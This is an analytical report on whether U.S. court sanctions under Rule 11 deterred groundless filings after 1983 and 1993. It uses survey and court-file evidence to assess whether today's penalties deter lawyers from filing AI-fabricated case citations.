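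More lawyers reported extra checking where judges were stricter. In the federal group, 71% said the rule had led them to look harder into the facts before filing, compared with 49% of the state group. For looking harder into the law, the figures were 63% and 45%. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 41 federal lawyers. But lawyers who specialise in federal cases may be more careful anyway, or have clients who can pay for more research.

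Many lawyers reported a change even though the risk of a sanction was well under 1% per case, perhaps partly because they were threatened with sanctions much more often than they were sanctioned. About 40% of the federal group had faced at least one formal request for sanctions, and 38% had received an informal warning from an opponent. The federal judges also gave warnings and believed that 59 out of 64 had worked. A warning causes the lawyer some embarrassment as soon as somebody notices a problem, whether or not a fine follows. This fits Nagin's view that much of deterrence comes from informal consequences.

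Stricter enforcement and extra checking in federal court did not seem to reduce frivolous filings further, though. About 38% of the federal lawyers thought the rule had reduced frivolous suits, defences and motions, compared with 49% of the state lawyers. Hess concludes that tougher enforcement would probably not bring more of the benefits the rule's supporters hoped for. His data don't quite support that conclusion, because chance could easily explain an 11-point gap when one group has 41 members.

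Two other surveys used the same questions. Melissa Nelken surveyed lawyers in Northern California, and a task force surveyed those in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Hess compares the results.

| Share reporting more checking because of Rule 11 | Eastern Washington | Northern California | Third Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, in the lawyer's own practice | 71% | 46% | 44% |
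| Law, in the lawyer's own practice | 63% | 33% | 35% |
| Facts, by opposing lawyers | 40% | 59% | 24% |
| Law, by opposing lawyers | 31% | 36% | 18% |

In every place surveyed, the rule increased checking of the facts more than checking of the law, and checking the law is the closer parallel to looking up a citation. In Washington and the Third Circuit, lawyers also reported far more improvement in themselves than in their opponents. The respondents may have been unusually careful or may have flattered themselves, but they also couldn't watch their opponents do research. In California, lawyers reported more improvement in their opponents' checking of facts than in their own. Hess thinks the Washington figures may be higher than those from the Third Circuit because he surveyed lawyers later, when they had more experience with the rule, and because requests for sanctions were about twice as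 common in Washington.

### What judges noticed

Judges see what lawyers file, so their views are some evidence of the sanctions' effect. In November 1990 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, sent a questionnaire to all 751 federal trial judges, and 564 completed it. Its *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) reports that, of the judges with an opinion, 41% thought the problem of groundless litigation had improved since 1983, 43% thought it had stayed the same, 8% thought it had become worse, and the rest said there had never been a problem.

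Judges rated the rule a modest deterrent. For groundless legal claims in complaints, the papers that start a lawsuit, 9% called it very effective, 37% moderately effective, 34% slightly effective and 15% not effective. They thought it worked less well against groundless denials in defendants' answers, where 29% called it not effective.

Judges rated other ways of controlling groundless cases more highly than Rule 11 sanctions. About 51% rated prompt rulings on motions to dismiss as very effective, and as many said the same of prompt rulings on motions for summary judgment, which can end a case before trial. The figures were 40% for conferences to narrow the issues, 31% for informal admonitions and 23% for Rule 11 sanctions. Deterrence theory would favour quick dismissal because it is a fast and fairly certain response to a bad case. But dismissal also removes the bad case directly, whether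 or not it discourages the next one, so the ratings don't show that it deters better. The researchers also point out that judges may have rated Rule 11 lower simply because they used it less.

Most judges saw little groundless litigation to deter. About 65% described it as a small or very small problem, and 61% estimated that they had seen ten or fewer groundless papers in the past year. With so few papers, a judge could hardly tell a one-third drop from ordinary year-to-year variation.

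### What happened after the rule was softened

In December 1993 sanctions became optional and the safe harbor took effect. If mandatory sanctions had been preventing many groundless filings, those filings should have returned. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed judges about this twice. Shapard, Cort and colleagues reported the 1995 survey in *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. Rauma and Willging (2005) reported the later one, which received 278 replies from 400 judges, in *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views*.

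The table shows how judges thought the problem of groundless litigation had changed since each amendment. For 2005 it includes only judges appointed before 1992, because Rauma and Willging asked newer judges to compare the present with their own first year on the bench.

| Judges' view of the problem | 1990 survey, since 1983 | 1995 survey, since 1993 | 2005 survey, since 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
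| Larger | 8% | 9% | 7% |
| The same | 43% | 68% | 48% |
| Smaller | 41% | 14% | 25% |
| Never a problem | 8% | 3% | 9% |
| Can't say | left out | 6% | 11% |

Both times, more judges thought the problem of groundless litigation had shrunk than thought it had grown. If mandatory sanctions had mattered much, the problem should have grown after they ended in 1993. The share of all judges who called groundless litigation at least a moderate problem also fell, from 40% in 1995 to 15% in 2005.

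Lonny Hoffman, a law professor who testified to Congress against a bill to bring back compulsory sanctions, argues in *The Case Against the Lawsuit Abuse Reduction Act of 2011* (2011) that the 1983 rule failed to deter groundless litigation and encouraged costly disputes over sanctions. The surveys only partly support the first claim, since four in ten judges saw an improvement after 1983 and between a third and two-thirds of lawyers said they had begun to check the law more carefully. They do suggest that, as far as judges could see, compulsory sanctions achieved little more than optional ones. Because the 1993 version still allowed fines, its record cannot show what would happen without any penalty. Lawyers may also have kept the habits they formed under the stricter rule.

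Judges' impressions are weak evidence either way. In 2005 the older judges were comparing, from memory, their current caseload with one from more than eleven years earlier. The safe harbor also changed what they saw, because a lawyer who withdraws a paper in time keeps a sanctions motion from reaching the judge. About 45% of the older judges said the safe harbor had reduced Rule 11 activity. Seeing fewer sanctions motions could easily have given judges the impression that lawyers were filing fewer groundless papers.

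Judges also seem to approve of whatever rule they have. In 1990, 80% told the Federal Judicial Center that the compulsory rule had a positive overall effect and that they wanted to keep it. In 2005, 87% preferred the optional version then in force, and 5% preferred the compulsory 1983 version. Some of these were different judges, and experience may have changed other judges' minds, but the pattern is also consistent with judges preferring the rule they are used to.

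Lawyers' answers depended on which side they worked for. In the 1995 survey, 39% of those who mainly represented plaintiffs said groundless litigation was not a problem, compared with 10% of those who mainly represented defendants. Only 1% of the plaintiffs' lawyers thought the problem had grown since 1993, while 10% of the defendants' lawyers did. The two groups' answers therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the softer rule had worked.

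### The claims that lawyers dropped

Critics of the 1983 rule worried most about its chilling effect, in which fear of a penalty deters legitimate conduct. New legal rights often begin as arguments that existing law does not support. One lawyer in Hess's survey wrote that environmental and civil rights law had grown out of ideas first considered extreme, and that Rule 11 would close the courts to such ideas. A lawyer who takes on a weak but honest case may gain little personally if it succeeds but would bear any sanction directly, so even a small risk of one could make them refuse the case.

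Some surveyed lawyers reported a chilling effect. In Hess's federal group, 23% had left out a claim or defence they thought had merit because they feared sanctions, and 15% had turned down a case they thought had merit. In Northern California the figures were 15% and 14%. A smaller share, 11% in Hess's federal group and 5% in the Third Circuit, said the rule had made them less willing to argue for a change in the law. Most lawyers therefore reported no chilling effect, and the 23% in Hess's federal group amounts to only nine or ten of 41 people.

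Supporters of the rule could reply that it was meant to make lawyers drop claims, and that the ones they dropped were probably weak. Lawyers are hardly impartial about whether their own claims have merit. A Federal Judicial Center researcher who read the files of civil rights cases in which judges had imposed sanctions found none in which a judge had punished a good-faith argument for changing the law. Only 5% of the 503 judges who answered the question thought the rule had impeded the law's development.

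But judges do not see the cases that lawyers decide not to file, and, as the researchers acknowledged, lawyers' fear of sanctions depends on what they believe courts will do. Even if every dropped claim was weak, some would have won. Suppose 100 plaintiffs each have a one-in-ten chance of winning. A threat that keeps all of them out of court spares about 90 defendants a pointless lawsuit, but it also stops about ten plaintiffs from winning. Lawyers cannot drop only the losing cases, because nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

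Judges and lawyers disagreed about whether Rule 11 should deter more groundless filings even if it also deterred some good ones. When Shapard and colleagues asked them, about 32% of judges and 37% of defendants' lawyers said it should, but only 11% of plaintiffs' lawyers did. Another 27% of plaintiffs' lawyers wanted a rule that protected good filings better even if it let through more groundless ones.

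The American Judicature Society survey results imply that, with other factors held constant, lawyers who mainly represented civil rights plaintiffs had roughly three times the odds of declining a case as plaintiffs' lawyers with no main speciality. Lawyers practising alone or in firms of up to three had about 1.7 times the odds of those in mid-sized firms. This could mean that civil rights lawyers and small firms were offered more weak cases. It could also mean that a fine of the same size frightens a small practice more than a large one, in which case the rule discouraged lawyers according to their resources as well as the quality of their cases. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

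### From weak arguments to invented cases

Nobody measured groundless filings before 1983. Kritzer and Zemans remark that the rule's drafters assumed there were many. Every federal district adopted the new rule on the same day, so none remained under the old rule for comparison. Researchers therefore had to ask people how things had changed, and they often asked those whose own diligence or judgment was in question. Hess's comparison of two court systems is the best substitute, but it covers only one county and includes only 41 federal lawyers.

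The 1983 rule also addressed a different problem from invented cases, because whether an argument is too weak to file is a matter of judgment, and no amount of research makes a long shot safe. A lawyer who feared the rule could avoid all risk only by not filing, which is why it chilled some claims. But a lawyer can check in minutes whether a case exists before citing it. The threat of penalties for fabricated citations should therefore deter fewer legitimate claims, at least among lawyers with access to a case-law database.

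Checking a citation is also more obviously useful than doing extra research before filing. Hess cites the objection that such research is not a benefit in itself, since most cases settle and some of the work is wasted. The objection is fair for weak arguments, because more reading may not make a lawyer abandon one, but looking up a citation reveals whether the case is real.

Under the 1983 rule, a lawyer with a doubtful claim usually knew it was doubtful, so the threat of sanctions gave them a reason to act on a worry they already had. Today's sanctions lack this advantage because lawyers who trust a chatbot, as Steven Schwartz did, have no such worry.

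## Who was sanctioned under the 1983 rule, and what did the disputes cost?

Unlike the surveys, court files do not depend on memory, because they record who asked for sanctions, against whom, and what the judge decided. In 1990 the Federal Judicial Center searched the records of five federal trial courts, in Arizona, the District of Columbia, Northern Georgia, Eastern Michigan and Western Texas. It chose these courts mainly because their records were computerised, so they may not be typical of the country.

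### The files of five courts

The search covered 55,328 civil cases. In 980 of them, a party had asked for Rule 11 sanctions or the judge had raised the matter unprompted. Many of the cases were still running, so the researchers projected the share that would involve such a dispute within a little over three years of filing (22 months in Michigan, where the computer records were newer). Their estimates range from 2.0% to 3.1%.

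The 980 cases produced 1,264 requests for sanctions, counting judges' own orders. Judges had ruled on 769 of these and imposed a sanction in 205 (27%). Another 342 never got a ruling, although the case or the disputed issue had ended.

| | Arizona | District of Columbia | Northern Georgia | Eastern Michigan | Western Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of cases with a sanctions dispute | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
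| Imposition rate, plaintiff's side | 35% | 27% | 34% | 35% | 36% |
| Imposition rate, defendant's side | 5% | 12% | 7% | 22% | 23% |
| Imposition rate, civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers | 7% | 12% | 17% | 26% | 23% |
| Imposition rate, everyone else | 28% | 22% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Median award to the opponent | $2,750 | $3,776 | $1,601 | $1,000 | $1,542 |

Judges in all five courts sanctioned the plaintiff's side (the client, the lawyer or both) more readily than the defendant's, though the gap in Michigan was small enough to be due to chance. Defendants also made more requests for sanctions. In total, judges sanctioned the plaintiff's side 153 times and the defendant's 41 times, nearly four to one. According to Hoffman, the Third Circuit's task force found a ratio of about three to one. *The Report of the Third Circuit Task Force* (Burbank, 1989) updates the task force's report.

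Plaintiffs attracted more requests partly because they file the complaint. Between 34% and 54% of requests targeted complaints, and only 4% or 5% targeted defendants' answers. That does not explain why requests against plaintiffs succeeded more often. Plaintiffs' papers may have been worse. Hoffman suggests another reason, which the Center's researcher Thomas Willging had raised in 1988. Judges often consider sanctions after dismissing the claim, and by then a legal theory that was uncertain at filing can look as if it never had a chance. The rule required judges to consider what the lawyer could reasonably have known at the time, but it is hard to ignore what became clear later.

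Most of the money went to the opposing party. Judges ordered the offender to pay that party's fees in 169 of the 205 rulings and a fine to the court in only 18. Awards ranged from $10 to $50,000, and 29 exceeded $5,000. Fifty rulings included a nonmonetary sanction, usually a reprimand or a condition on future filings, and one led to a lawyer's suspension from practice.

Judges rarely started sanctions proceedings themselves, but in 34 of the 67 orders where they did, they did not first order the person to explain why a sanction was undeserved. Nineteen of the 34 orders targeted people without lawyers, 14 of them prisoners, and the other 15 concerned lawyers or people who had one. The ten Arizona orders were mild, since they only required prisoners to add an extra certification to later papers, but the prisoners presumably had no chance to object.

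Self-represented people also made up 22 of the 54 recipients of sanctions in civil rights cases. In Georgia, Michigan and Texas, awards against them were below $1,000 less often than awards in cases with lawyers. The researchers had expected the opposite, since people without lawyers can often afford less. They guessed that judges expected concern for reputation to help deter lawyers, but thought self-represented litigants needed a larger sum. The numbers are small, and the files showed little or no formal effort to collect the money, so the awards may have cost people less than their size suggests.

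### Did judges treat civil rights plaintiffs more harshly?

Judges in the five courts granted 7% to 26% of sanctions requests against civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers, compared with 22% to 33% of requests against everyone else. These figures suggest that the rule did not fall hardest on civil rights claims, contrary to what critics said.

Hoffman's account is much bleaker. He cites a 1988 Center study in which civil rights cases made up 22.3% of published Rule 11 cases but only 7.6% of all filings, and he reports that judges granted more than 70% of sanctions requests against civil rights and job discrimination plaintiffs. Tobias (1992) writes in *Environmental Litigation and Rule 11* that in many districts judges were nearly three times as likely to sanction civil rights plaintiffs as other litigants.

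These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different people and different years. The Center's low rates exclude people without lawyers, whom judges sanctioned often, and defendants in civil rights cases. Including both groups raises the imposition rate in civil rights cases to between 25% and 41%. The harsher figures mostly describe the rule's first five years, when Hoffman thinks the treatment was worst, while the five courts' files begin in 1987.

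The largest difference is between sanctions per ruling and sanctions per case. The Center counted 57 sanctions in 5,397 civil rights cases (1.06%) and 148 in the other 49,931 cases (0.30%). By this measure, civil rights cases were about three and a half times as likely to end in a sanction, which supports Tobias. Counting only sanctions on plaintiffs with lawyers lowers the civil rights rate to about 0.46%, still above the 0.30% for all parties in other cases. The comparison is rough because the other cases include routine matters, such as recovering unpaid student loans, where there is little to argue about.

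A lawyer deciding whether to take a client cares more about the risk per case than the rate per ruling, because the risk per case includes the chance of facing a sanctions request at all. An estimated 3.6% to 6.9% of civil rights cases had a sanctions dispute, about double the share for contract cases in every court except the District of Columbia, where the two were nearly equal. Many of those requests failed, but the lawyer still had to answer them without pay. Civil rights lawyers could therefore reasonably feel exposed, even though the Center also had reason to find that judges did not single them out.

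### What published opinions left out

The figures also disagree because many of them come from published opinions. The Center reviewed those opinions as well, and the results in its full report, *Rule 11*, look quite different from the results for the files.

| | Published opinions, 1984–1989 | Files of the five courts |
|---|---|---|
| Imposition rate, all rulings | 43% | 20% to 31% |
| Imposition rate, plaintiff's side | 46% | 27% to 36% |
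| Imposition rate, defendant's side | 35% | 5% to 23% |
| Imposition rate, civil rights cases | 56% | 25% to 41% |
| Median award to the opponent | $3,735 | $1,000 to $3,776 |
| Largest awards | Nine above $100,000 | None above $50,000 |

Published opinions make sanctions look more likely and more severe than they were. This is probably because a judge can deny a request for sanctions in a line but has more reason to write and publish an explanation when ordering a lawyer to pay thousands of dollars, though the researchers did not know how judges chose what to publish.

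Most of the activity also never appeared in published opinions. The five districts produced 66 published Rule 11 opinions from 1983 through 1989, but the search of their files, which covered a shorter period, found nearly 1,000 cases with a sanctions dispute and 769 rulings. The share of activity that led to published opinions also varied from place to place. Two districts, Southern New York and Northern Illinois, accounted for 38% of all published Rule 11 opinions by trial courts, and ten judges wrote a fifth of them.

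The Third Circuit task force reported a smaller gap, according to Hoffman, with fewer than 40% of Rule 11 decisions there published or available in the commercial databases Lexis and Westlaw. The Center left out opinions that appeared only on Westlaw, which would account for part of the difference. Tobias cites an estimate by two of the Center's researchers that 1% to 10% of rulings appear in reported decisions.

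Even a correct count of published opinions is easy to misread. A 1988 study by law professor Georgene Vairo, which Hoffman cites, covered 680 cases. Judges found plaintiffs in violation in 46.9% of them and defendants in 10.9%, but 536 of the cases concerned plaintiffs. If the remaining 144 all concerned defendants, judges found a violation in about 60% of the cases against plaintiffs and 51% of those against defendants, so most of the fourfold gap came from opponents targeting plaintiffs more often, and only a little from judges' decisions.

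Collections of court decisions about AI errors leave out the errors that an opponent let pass or a judge dealt with informally, because those produce no opinion. The most dramatic cases are the most likely to produce one. A collection can therefore show that judges punish a type of conduct and roughly how much they order people to pay, but not how common the conduct is or what share of the people caught end up paying.

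### The same case before different judges

The files also showed that a sanction could depend on the judge. In Arizona, one judge imposed sanctions in none of his or her rulings, another in 11% and a third in 57%. Rates also varied between judges by more than chance would explain in Georgia and Michigan, but not in Texas or the District of Columbia. These differences could have an innocent cause. One judge may have received worse filings, or may have thrown out weak claims so early that nobody asked for sanctions.

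An earlier experiment ruled out that explanation by giving different judges the same cases. For *An Empirical Study of Rule 11 Sanctions*, the psychologist Kassin (1985) wrote to 474 active federal trial judges, and 292 replied. Each judge read one of ten case summaries, two to four pages long and adapted from published cases in which one side had asked for sanctions. Kassin assigned the summaries at random, except that no judge got a case from their own district, and removed any sign of the original decision. The judges then stated whether the filing broke Rule 11, whether the breach was deliberate, and whether they would make the offender pay the other side's legal fees.

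| Subject of the case | Judges | Saw a violation | Would award fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark | 36 | 97% | 86% |
| Tax | 36 | 83% | 66% |
| Civil rights | 29 | 76% | 61% |
| Civil rights (dismissed deputy sheriff) | 32 | 66% | 58% |
| Contract | 23 | 70% | 52% |
| Job discrimination | 34 | 59% | 44% |
| Securities | 19 | 37% | 30% |
| Voting rights | 24 | 38% | 26% |
| Securities | 27 | 37% | 19% |
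| Racketeering | 28 | 21% | 11% |

Only the trademark and racketeering cases have figures near zero or 100%, as every row would if the judges had agreed. Averaged over the ten cases, two judges picked at random would have disagreed about awarding fees roughly 40% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins. In the case of the dismissed deputy sheriff, who claimed he should have had a hearing, 12 judges saw a deliberate violation, 9 an accidental one and 11 none.

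Some of the disagreement came from judges who still applied the old bad-faith test. Of the 76 judges who saw an accidental violation, 26 would have imposed no penalty. Judges also differed on the purpose of sanctions. Most thought it was mainly deterrence, but those who saw it chiefly as compensation for the opponent were the most willing to award fees (61%, compared with 35% of those who saw it mainly as punishment).

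Judges who had imposed sanctions at least twice in the previous year were also more likely to award fees in the hypothetical case: 58% would have done so, compared with 41% of the others. Kassin had assigned the cases at random, so the difference must come mostly from the judges, but neither their region nor their years on the bench explained it. The judges were also poor at predicting their colleagues' rulings, and tended to assume that others would rule as they had.

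Kassin ran the experiment less than two years after the new rule took effect. Judges may have converged once they had more practice, but the Arizona figures suggest that the disagreement lasted at least until the end of the decade. A short written summary also leaves out things a real judge would know, such as how the lawyer behaved in earlier hearings.

Appeals did not clearly fix the problem. The Center called agreement between trial and appeals courts in its five districts high because the appeals courts had upheld 18 of the 22 rulings they had decided. But they upheld all ten refusals to impose sanctions and only 8 of the 12 sanctions. In published appeals, which probably overstate the reversal rate, courts upheld 108 sanctions and reversed 69. In about 13 of those reversals, the appeals court concluded that the sanctioned claim or defence had been right.

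Unpredictable penalties are poor deterrents because a lawyer who cannot tell what a judge will accept has to guess how much research is enough. Judges are less likely to disagree about whether a cited case exists, but they can still differ over whether a careless lawyer deserves a fine, a reprimand or nothing. The judges Kassin studied disagreed about the penalty even when they agreed that a violation had occurred.

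### How disputes about sanctions multiplied

The 1983 rule produced side disputes that lawyers called "satellite litigation" because they circled the main case without helping to decide it. The rule encouraged these disputes. Before 1983, a defendant's lawyer who asked a judge to dismiss a weak complaint had little reason to request sanctions too. Under the new rule, the lawyer could make that request by adding a paragraph to the motion, with almost no extra work, and a judge who found a violation had to impose a sanction, usually payment of the defendant's legal fees.

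In the files of the five courts, about 15% of the requests that ran their course led to a fee award, and the awards that stated an amount averaged about $4,000. A request was therefore worth roughly $600 on average to the side that made it, if the other side paid. That would hardly justify a long separate brief, but it made adding a boilerplate paragraph worthwhile. The Center's researchers suspected that many of the requests without a ruling were boilerplate that judges saw no need to answer.

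The plaintiff's lawyer now had money and a reputation to defend as well as a client. Withdrawing the complaint did not protect the lawyer, because the 1983 rule had no safe harbor. The committee that drafts the rules later acknowledged that some litigants had kept doubtful arguments because they feared that dropping them would look like an admission. So the lawyer filed a response, as happened in about two-thirds of disputes. Rule 11 also covered the request for sanctions, since it was a signed paper, so the lawyer could reply that the request was groundless and ask for sanctions in return. Kassin mentions a federal judge in Pennsylvania who had sanctioned a defendant for an improper sanctions motion by December 1983, four months after the rule took effect.

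In the Center's 1990 survey, half of the judges with an opinion thought that a request for sanctions usually made the opposing lawyers more hostile to each other, and 31% thought that many or most requests were themselves groundless. A request could also create a conflict between lawyer and client, since the lawyer's best defence might be that the client had supplied false facts. About two-thirds of judges had seen this in at least a few cases. But only 20% thought that requests usually hindered settlement.

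Hoffman's claim that the rule set off an "avalanche" of disputes relies on Vairo's count of nearly 7,000 reported decisions in under ten years, which may be too high. When the Center searched for published opinions from 1984 to 1989, it found 2,690 that might involve Rule 11, but only 1,181 of them dealt with sanctions under the rule. The rest mentioned it in passing or by analogy. If Vairo's total includes similar mentions, the number that dealt with sanctions could be less than half as large.

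Reported decisions leave out most sanctions activity, so the number of disputes was certainly far higher than 7,000. The five courts alone had over 1,200 sanctions requests in about three and a half years. Relative to the number of cases, though, the burden was modest. A lawyer with 50 federal cases could expect a sanctions dispute in one or two of them.

The work per dispute was also limited. Judges in the five courts held 250 hearings on sanctions, only 18 of which involved evidence. They wrote 456 opinions dealing with Rule 11, which gave the subject between 1.2 and 2.5 pages on average. But lawyers filed 1,264 requests and 854 written responses for 205 sanctions, or about ten papers per sanction, and nobody measured what those papers cost the clients.

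Of the 452 judges who answered the question, 72% said the rule's benefits outweighed the time they themselves spent on it. This fits the files, where a typical dispute took a judge little time. But lawyers and clients did most of the work, so the judges' answers do not show that the rule was worth its total cost.

### Why the rulemakers softened the rule in 1993

In 1990 the committee that drafts the federal civil rules asked for comments on Rule 11 and, according to Hoffman, received more criticism and suggestions than at any time in its half-century. It commissioned the Center's study and held a hearing in New Orleans in February 1991. Its chairman, Judge Sam Pointer, reported that the criticisms were "frequently exaggerated or premised on faulty assumptions" but had some merit. The committee accepted that the rule had affected plaintiffs more often and more severely than defendants, sometimes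 made trouble for people with novel arguments, and caused friction between lawyers. It also found that the normal sanction had become paying the other side's costs, and that most Rule 11 motions had failed after taking up everyone's time.

The proposed changes targeted the incentives that had multiplied the disputes. A party would have to serve a sanctions motion separately, which ruled out boilerplate requests in other motions, and the safe harbor would give lawyers a reason to drop doubtful arguments. A judge acting without a motion would no longer be able to award fees to the opponent. Judges would have to give notice and hear the person's side before imposing any sanction, which addressed the complaint about unannounced orders.

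The first draft, from August 1991, still said that a judge who found a violation "shall" impose a sanction. The committee was trying to keep sanctions mandatory while removing the financial incentive to request them. The final 1993 text also let judges decide whether to impose one. Because all the changes took effect together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed to the drop in sanctions motions that followed.

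Some of the disputes may have moved from Rule 11 to other sanctioning powers. Hoffman cites research by the law professor Danielle Kie Hart showing that judges imposed more sanctions under other powers after 1993, including their inherent power and section 1927, the statute on lawyers who multiply proceedings, neither of which has a safe harbor. In the Southern District of New York, Hart counted slightly fewer than 200 motions under section 1927 and nearly twice as many under Rule 11 over the same period.

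## Have fabricated citations become rarer since courts began punishing them?

Most of what is known about fabricated citations comes from court decisions, which may give a distorted picture, as published opinions did of the 1983 rule. Damien Charlotin, a research fellow at the business school HEC Paris, collects these decisions in a database. In October 2026 it listed 2,203 matters worldwide, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?*. The yearly count of decisions has risen every year since *Mata*, but the number of errors may have followed a different trend.

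### What the database shows

Charlotin lists decisions in which the judge did more than mention AI briefly and concluded, or at least suggested, that someone in the case had used hallucinated material. He also includes some in which AI use remained unproven, which he calls a judgment call. A decision that only warns a litigant counts the same as one that suspends a lawyer.

The legal-data company Vaquill (2026) downloaded the database's own file on 12 October 2026 and counted the US entries that involved lawyers. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for the Maryland State Bar Association, Langham (2026) counted all US entries on 27 July.

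| US decisions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July | 2026, to 10 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 37 | 524 | 668 | about 920 |
| Lawyers | 4 | 14 | 208 | 256 | 361 |
| Self-represented litigants | about 7 | about 23 | 308 | 405 | about 550 |

The two counts nearly match where they overlap, with 207 lawyer entries for 2025 in Vaquill's and 208 in Langham's. The figures marked "about" come from subtracting one count from another, so they may be off by a few, especially if Charlotin has since added older decisions.

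The steepest growth came in 2025. In May 2026 Charlotin told *Scientific American* (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*) that the list had seemed to grow exponentially the previous autumn but had since levelled off at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Later totals support his account, with 1,264 decisions from 2026 listed by October, or about 400 a quarter. US lawyer entries were still rising slowly, from about 37 a month before late July to about 43 a month afterwards.

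Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants gives a rough test of deterrence. Lawyers have a licence and a professional reputation to lose, so if the threat of punishment were working on them, their share of the entries should have fallen. It was 38% in 2023 and 2024 combined, 40% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 up to October. That share should also have fallen because self-represented litigants were bringing more cases. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that they started an average of 6,423 federal civil cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152 before it, while cases brought by lawyers fell by 3%. The test is weak, because lawyers may have adopted AI faster or judges may be more willing to write about a lawyer's error, but it shows no sign that lawyers became more careful than self-represented litigants.

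The kind of error did change among lawyers. Lawyers accounted for 21 of the 50 newest entries in the database in late January 2026, and 20 of those 21 involved at least one invented court decision. In late April they accounted for 19 of the newest 50, and only 11 of those involved an invented decision. The other eight involved false quotations, misdescribed cases or other invented material. Self-represented litigants showed no such shift, with invented decisions in 26 of 28 entries in January and 28 of 31 in April. Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle* that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, remarked in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations.

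This pattern would appear if some lawyers had begun to do the easy part of verification, looking up whether a case exists without reading it. It would also appear if lawyers had switched to research tools that search real case law, without doing any extra checking. Forty entries are too few to determine the cause.

### How the penalties grew

The early penalties were mostly small. After the $5,000 penalty in *Mata*, a Texas federal judge fined a lawyer $2,000 in November 2024 for a filing drafted with the chatbot Claude, and a Wyoming judge fined one lawyer $3,000 and two others $1,000 each in February 2025. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) lists both cases. It also lists a much heavier penalty from November 2023, when Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, with 90 days to be served, after he noticed that his citations were false, kept quiet and then blamed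 an intern.

A federal judge in Alabama reasoned differently in *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in July 2025. A law firm partner had added ChatGPT's citations to two motions without checking them, and two colleagues had signed the motions. The judge held that reprimands and modest fines were not deterring lawyers enough, given how many similar cases there were to cite. She imposed no fine, but she publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She released the firm and two other lawyers without sanction. A large firm can easily pay a few thousand dollars, but a lawyer removed from a case has to explain it to the client. The penalty therefore relies on the informal consequences that Nagin thinks account for most of the deterrent effect.

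Two lawyers in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, were ordered to pay the largest sum, $110,204.38. Three briefs contained 15 nonexistent cases and made-up quotations attributed to eight real authorities. In December 2025 the judge imposed fines of $500 for each fake case and $1,000 for each authority with fake quotations, a total of $15,500, and in March 2026 added $94,704.38 for the other side's legal fees. The judge also permanently dismissed the client's claims. The penalties were severe partly because the lawyers had deleted the fake citations from their amended briefs but kept the statements of law that rested on them, which the court called a "coverup".

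In 2026 the appeals courts became stricter as well. In March the Sixth Circuit ordered two lawyers in *Whiting v. City of Athens* to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' full fees for the appeal. The court wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". The lawyers had refused to answer its questions, including whether they had used AI. In June the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months in *Lnu v. Blanche*, mainly because they had not been candid about AI use. Suspension in one forum can lead to others. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals barred one of the two from immigration courts for the same six months. In November the Ohio Supreme Court suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely, partly for dishonesty about four invented cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*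 (2026).

These cases make the news, and they suggest a steadier escalation than the full record does. Langham found monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 US entries from 2025 (19%), but in only 58 of 668 from the first seven months of 2026 (9%). The most common range was $1,000 to $5,000 in both years, and penalties above $50,000 were rare in both, with four in 2025 and two in 2026. The mix of lawyers and self-represented litigants hardly changed, so it can't explain the drop in the share fined. Some 2026 entries were orders for a lawyer to explain, and fines may have followed later, but judges also seem to be handling many routine cases with warnings. Someone deciding whether to check a draft now faces a much worse possible outcome than before, but perhaps a lower chance of being fined if caught.

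### Why a rising count does not show that penalties fail

Several judges and commentators have taken the growing number of cases as proof that penalties don't work. Robert Freund, a lawyer who tracks the cases, reasons this way in Slashdot's *'AI Slop' in Court Filings*, a repost of a press report from late 2025: "The proof is that it continues to happen." But the number of entries in the database is a product of three quantities:

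entries = (AI-assisted filings) × (share with a fabricated citation) × (share of those that reach the database)

Penalties are supposed to reduce the middle quantity, but if the other two grow fast enough, the count will rise even while penalties are working. In the example below, entries rise fivefold from Year 1 to Year 2, and two very different histories could explain the increase.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, if people check more | Year 2, if people check less |
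|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Share with a fabricated citation | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Filings with a fabricated citation | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share that reach the database | 10% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Entries | 100 | 500 | 500 |

The error rate per filing halves when people check more and doubles when they check less, but readers can't tell which has happened from the bottom row alone.

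All three quantities are hard to observe, but there is some evidence on the first. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) tested 200 random federal complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. The sample under-represents self-represented litigants, so the true figures may be higher.

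Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Pangram is a proprietary black box and that the study relies on a single working paper as evidence of its accuracy. Pangram flagged almost no complaints from before 2023, which answers part of this objection, because a detector that mistook ordinary legal prose for AI output would have flagged many of them. That result doesn't show how much AI text Pangram misses. A more basic limit is that complaints mainly allege facts, while most citations to case law appear in later briefs, which nobody has sampled.

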